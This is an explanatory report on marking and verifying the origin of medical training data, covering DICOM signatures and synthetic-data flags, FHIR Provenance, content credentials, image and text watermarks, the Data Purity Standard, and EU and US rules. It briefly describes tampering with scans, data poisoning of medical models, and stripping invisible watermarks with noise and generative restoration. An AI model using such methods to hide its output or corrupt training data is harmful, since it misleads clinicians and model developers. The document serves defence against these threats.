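### DICOM's signatures and its field for synthetic data

DICOM has one type of signature for the scanner and another for the person who approves the image. According to DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2024), the scanner's signature can show that nobody has altered the pixels since the file was made, and the approver's can show that the image is the same one the technician or physician saw. If the scanner's signature failed but the approver's was valid, the change probably happened before the approver looked at the image. This information would have been useful in the experiment where radiologists diagnosed cancer from added tumours.

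Both signatures are optional, and so are certified time stamps. Without a certified time stamp, a signature doesn't prove when somebody made it. The standard still accepts MD5, an old fingerprint method, despite including a note that warns against its use. Two different files can be built to have the same MD5 fingerprint, so a dishonest creator could sign one and later swap in the other.

A digital signature covers only the fields its creator chose, according to LEADTOOLS's software manual *Working with Digital Signatures*. If the patient's name isn't among them, someone could file a genuine scan under another patient's name and the signature would still be valid.

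DICOM's *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024), finalised in March 2024, added a field to the standard for marking synthetic files. The field is set to YES if some or all of the content is artificial, so it covers both a real scan with a painted-in tumour and a scan generated entirely by software. Anything derived from a synthetic file should also be marked YES. Another entry can record the equipment that produced the data, which matters because other fields in a synthetic file may be deliberately fictional. For example, they can give the model of the scanner that the software imitates, or an X-ray tube voltage even though no X-rays were used.

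This field is also optional, so a scan with a blank field might be real, or it might come from a generator that never fills in the field. According to the proposal itself, the field won't stop deliberate deception, because "such bad actors would ignore this flag".

For synthetic data made without intent to deceive, though, a label works much better than a detector. In the archive of a million images with 10,000 fakes, the checker that is right 75% of the time cut the share of fakes to about 0.3%, but it also removed 247,500 real images. If 60% of the fakes were correctly labeled YES, deleting those would leave 4,000 fakes among 994,000 images, or about 0.4%, without removing any real ones.

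### Origin fields in health records

Hospitals exchange notes, test results and diagnoses in a format called FHIR, which the standards body HL7 maintains. FHIR has a type of record called Provenance that only describes other records. A Provenance record identifies the record it covers, the people, organisations or devices responsible, the time, and any earlier records used to produce it. It can also hold a digital signature. For an AI-drafted note, a hospital could list both the scribe software and the doctor as contributors.

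HL7's vocabulary also includes a tag for information asserted by artificial intelligence, and HL7 has drafted a guide to AI transparency that builds on it. If the tag covers a whole note, a developer who excluded every tagged note would also lose the sentences that clinicians had added, which may be the most valuable part for training. Tagging each sentence would solve this, but the record software would have to track every edit.

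Content credentials do a similar job for ordinary pictures, video and documents. They come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The program that creates a file adds a signed statement of how it made the file and whether it used AI. A program that later edits the file can add its own statement that refers to the earlier one, forming the kind of chain the resized X-ray needs.

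OpenAI has attached these credentials to images from ChatGPT since 2024, so a fake X-ray from ChatGPT may well come with a label. But a screenshot has no credentials, and converting the file to another format can also remove them.

### Evidence of use in hospitals

Software for signing scans has existed for years. OFFIS's *SiCreatorProfile Class Reference*, for example, documents the creator's signature in a free DICOM toolkit. There seems to be no public survey of how many hospitals use such software. Signing probably isn't routine, since RSNA reports that Tordjman's team was still recommending automatic signatures in 2026.

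Basic origin fields in health records are more common. US certification rules have required record software to be able to share the author's organisation and a time stamp. These fields would help a developer find all the notes from one clinic, but they don't record whether a person or a program wrote the text.

There appears to be no published case of a developer using signatures, FHIR's AI tag or content credentials to remove false records from a medical training corpus. Many public image collections consist of JPEG or PNG copies, which have no DICOM fields to check.

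### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is a faint pattern hidden in the content, so it can remain when the file loses its labels. In an image, software makes tiny changes to the brightness of many pixels, and a detector with the right key looks for the pattern. Tordjman's team recommends a watermark that carries the owner's identity. This would help to trace a scan after de-identification, but a watermark that identified the patient would undo the de-identification.

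Xuandong Zhao and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can remove many invisible watermarks by adding noise to an image and restoring it with a generative model. If a mark is meant to show that a scan is genuine, it may be a worse problem for the mark to survive tampering. A pattern strong enough to survive compression could also survive the insertion of a small tumour, since most of the image stays the same.

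A text watermark changes the choice of words. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in 2023, the program uses each word to divide the vocabulary for the next one into "green" and "red" groups, and makes the green words slightly more likely. If the groups are equal in size, a 200-word note written by a person would contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. The probability that such a note would contain 140 or more green words by chance is less than one in 100 million.

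If a doctor then rewrites half of the note, the untouched half still has about 70 green words, but the new half has only about 50, for a total of 120. About 0.3% of notes written entirely by people would contain at least that many, or roughly 3,000 in an archive of a million. Medical text also offers the method few choices of words, because there may be only one correct word for a drug or a dose, and a program that favoured a different one would be dangerous.

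### The Data Purity Standard

The most detailed proposal for AI-written notes is the Data Purity Standard, which Shih presents as an exploratory framework. When an AI model drafts a note, the record software would automatically add a watermark to the text or attach a signed description of the note's origin. The doctor would edit and sign the note as usual. Developers could then filter the marked notes out of their training data.

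Hospitals would also keep "Human Vaults", separate stores of documents written and edited without generative AI, such as pathology reports, signed discharge summaries and the conclusions of tumour boards (meetings where specialists discuss a cancer patient). A committee would control access and audit the contents. Developers could use the vaults to recalibrate models that had drifted.

Shih acknowledges several drawbacks. Older record systems would need expensive changes, and different hospitals' systems might not be able to read each other's marks. Filtering would leave less data, and old records written by people also contain old prejudices.

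The vaults would be harder to fill than the proposal suggests because a third of US hospitals already used AI to write discharge summaries in 2025, according to Richwine and colleagues. Records are also marked only if the software adds the mark. If a doctor asks a chatbot on a phone for a summary and types it into the chart, the record system will treat it as human writing.

Keeping some marked notes may be better than discarding them all, because Jeong and colleagues got useful training data from corrected AI drafts after filtering the edits.

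### A false note with a valid signature

A signature shows who holds the key and that the file hasn't changed since signing, but not that the content is true. If a real doctor signs a false note, the note passes every check. Shih concedes the same about AI-written notes, writing that provenance marking "does not establish factual correctness". The Human Vaults would also admit the doctor's false note, because a person wrote it.

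Digital signatures would make some frauds harder. If Medicare had required one from the doctor on each catheter order, the group behind the 2023 claims would have had to steal the doctors' signing keys as well as use their names. A certified time stamp would also show that somebody added a diagnosis months after a visit, but not why.

Knowing which clinic produced each record also helps after someone proves a fraud, because the developer can remove that clinic's records and retrain the model. Without this information, the developer may have to delete whole categories, as Medicare did with two catheter codes.

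### What EU law requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has the most direct rules on medical training data. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that needs an outside assessment before sale. Developers must have suitable practices for collecting data and address where the data came from. The data must also be as free of errors as possible for its purpose. Article 15 requires, where appropriate, protection against attempts to manipulate the training data.

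None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing the technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

Older products get a further exemption. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A device trained on poor data and launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years. The amendment does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.

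The amendment did not change Article 10's core requirements on data quality, but it could narrow where they apply. The European Commission can now limit specific duties, including those in Articles 10 and 15, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. Medical device law regulates training data much less than Article 10 does, so the Commission may have little room to limit Article 10's duties for medical devices.

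MedTech Europe (2026), the device industry's trade association, had argued for a bigger change, in which the AI requirements would be put into medical device law to avoid overlapping obligations. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* reports that machinery got such an arrangement but medical devices did not. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a similar move for medical devices. If that became law, Articles 10 and 15 would no longer apply directly to these devices, and the protection those articles provide would depend on what lawmakers wrote into the device rules.

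AI scribes usually fall outside Article 10 because most of them aren't medical devices. But Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a way that software can detect. It took effect on 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. A scribe that turns a conversation into a note seems to do more than that, but the limits of the exemption are untested. The duty falls on the AI's provider, so a hospital could lose the mark when it copies the text into a chart.

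The amended Act makes an exception that lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to look for bias, but only if synthetic or anonymised data can't do the job. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. This protects patients, but it may prevent a later investigator from repeating the test.

### What US law requires

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that counts as a medical device. Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that developers describe how a device's training and test data were collected, where the data came from and how they established the right answers. The draft also lists data poisoning among the security threats for developers to consider. FDA guidance, draft or final, does not bind companies, but a company that ignores it can expect more questions from the agency.

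Since 2023, a separate statute has required makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to show reasonable assurance that the devices are secure and to plan for fixing vulnerabilities. These requirements cover break-ins better than false records from staff with ordinary access. Abtahi and colleagues note that regulators and clinical validation rarely require developers to test a model against deliberate attacks.

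Hospitals are about to lose another source of information, the facts they receive about predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, that come with certified record software. Since January 2025, developers of software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) have had to give users 31 facts about each such tool. These include what data it was trained on, who funded it, how the developer validated it and its known risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the change.

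ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5, 2026) repeals this requirement. GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a review of the rule for Congress, gives the rule's main effective date as 28 December 2026, so the duty to disclose still formally stands in early December. The certification programme is voluntary, but developers have a strong reason to comply because hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes.

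ONC's proposed rule would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), but the final rule removes 14. ONC still repealed the AI disclosures, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed this. HTI-5 also ends these developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

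The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Who must comply | Status | Does it require checking records against patients? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Developers of high-risk AI, including many medical devices | Applies to devices from 2 August 2028 | No, but data must be as free of errors as possible |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The same developers | Applies to devices from 2 August 2028 | No |
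| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative AI | In force | No |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Nobody is legally bound | Recommendations | No |
| US device security statute | Makers of connected devices | In force | No |
| US disclosure of training data | Developers of certified record software | Ends on 28 December 2026 | No |

Article 10 comes closest to requiring companies to check that their data are true. A company that had trained a device on the stroke table from Kaggle would have to explain where the data came from, which it could not do. Outside assessors can also get access to training data when they need it. But a company could fully document the origin of insurance claims that contain false diagnoses, and the assessors would see the same codes that the company saw. The article doesn't specifically require anyone to re-examine a sample of patients.

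Other laws address whether a record is true, but mostly before it reaches a developer. US law punishes people who knowingly submit false claims to Medicare, and Medicare Advantage insurers must certify that their diagnosis data is accurate to the best of their knowledge. EU data protection law requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate personal data. That duty ends once the data is truly anonymous, as it often is when developers receive it.

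### Objections about cost and old data

Developers' main complaint is the cost of compliance. The US health department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). That estimate covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the AI disclosures cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the makers of record software, welcomed several of the certification changes but did not single out the disclosures.

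ONC also argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care. Nonalgorithmic accepts this but replies that the real readers were the hospital committees that choose and monitor AI tools. It recommends writing the 31 items into purchase contracts and asking for them again with every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power, and the federal rule gave it the same information as everyone else.

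Computing and storing signatures costs little. A typical RSA signature takes up 256 bytes, while a CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels at two bytes each takes up 524,288, so the signature adds about 0.05%. The main expense is managing the keys and changing every program that handles the file. Shih replies that software can do the logging in the background and cites a prototype for health records, but the prototype doesn't show what it would cost to connect thousands of hospitals.

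Old records are a harder problem because they can no longer be signed at creation. A rule that allowed only marked data would exclude decades of records, including those from before AI scribes, which are especially useful for guarding against model collapse. It would also hurt training on rare diseases, which have few records.

People could instead validate old datasets. Dominy describes a register of validated datasets in which an outside service would certify the data, and authors would need a certificate to publish a study. That would go further than TRIPOD+AI, under which researchers are only asked to report their sources. Dominy would also protect the stored data with a blockchain, a shared log that is very hard to rewrite. Like a signature, a blockchain would preserve false records too, so the system's value depends on how thoroughly the certifiers check the data.

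Hospitals could also sign their existing archives now, which would let them prove that nobody had changed older notes and scans since the signing. Signing would not detect or correct falsehoods already in the files. If Kaiser signed its archive today, any false diagnoses its doctors added between 2009 and 2018 would get valid signatures too.
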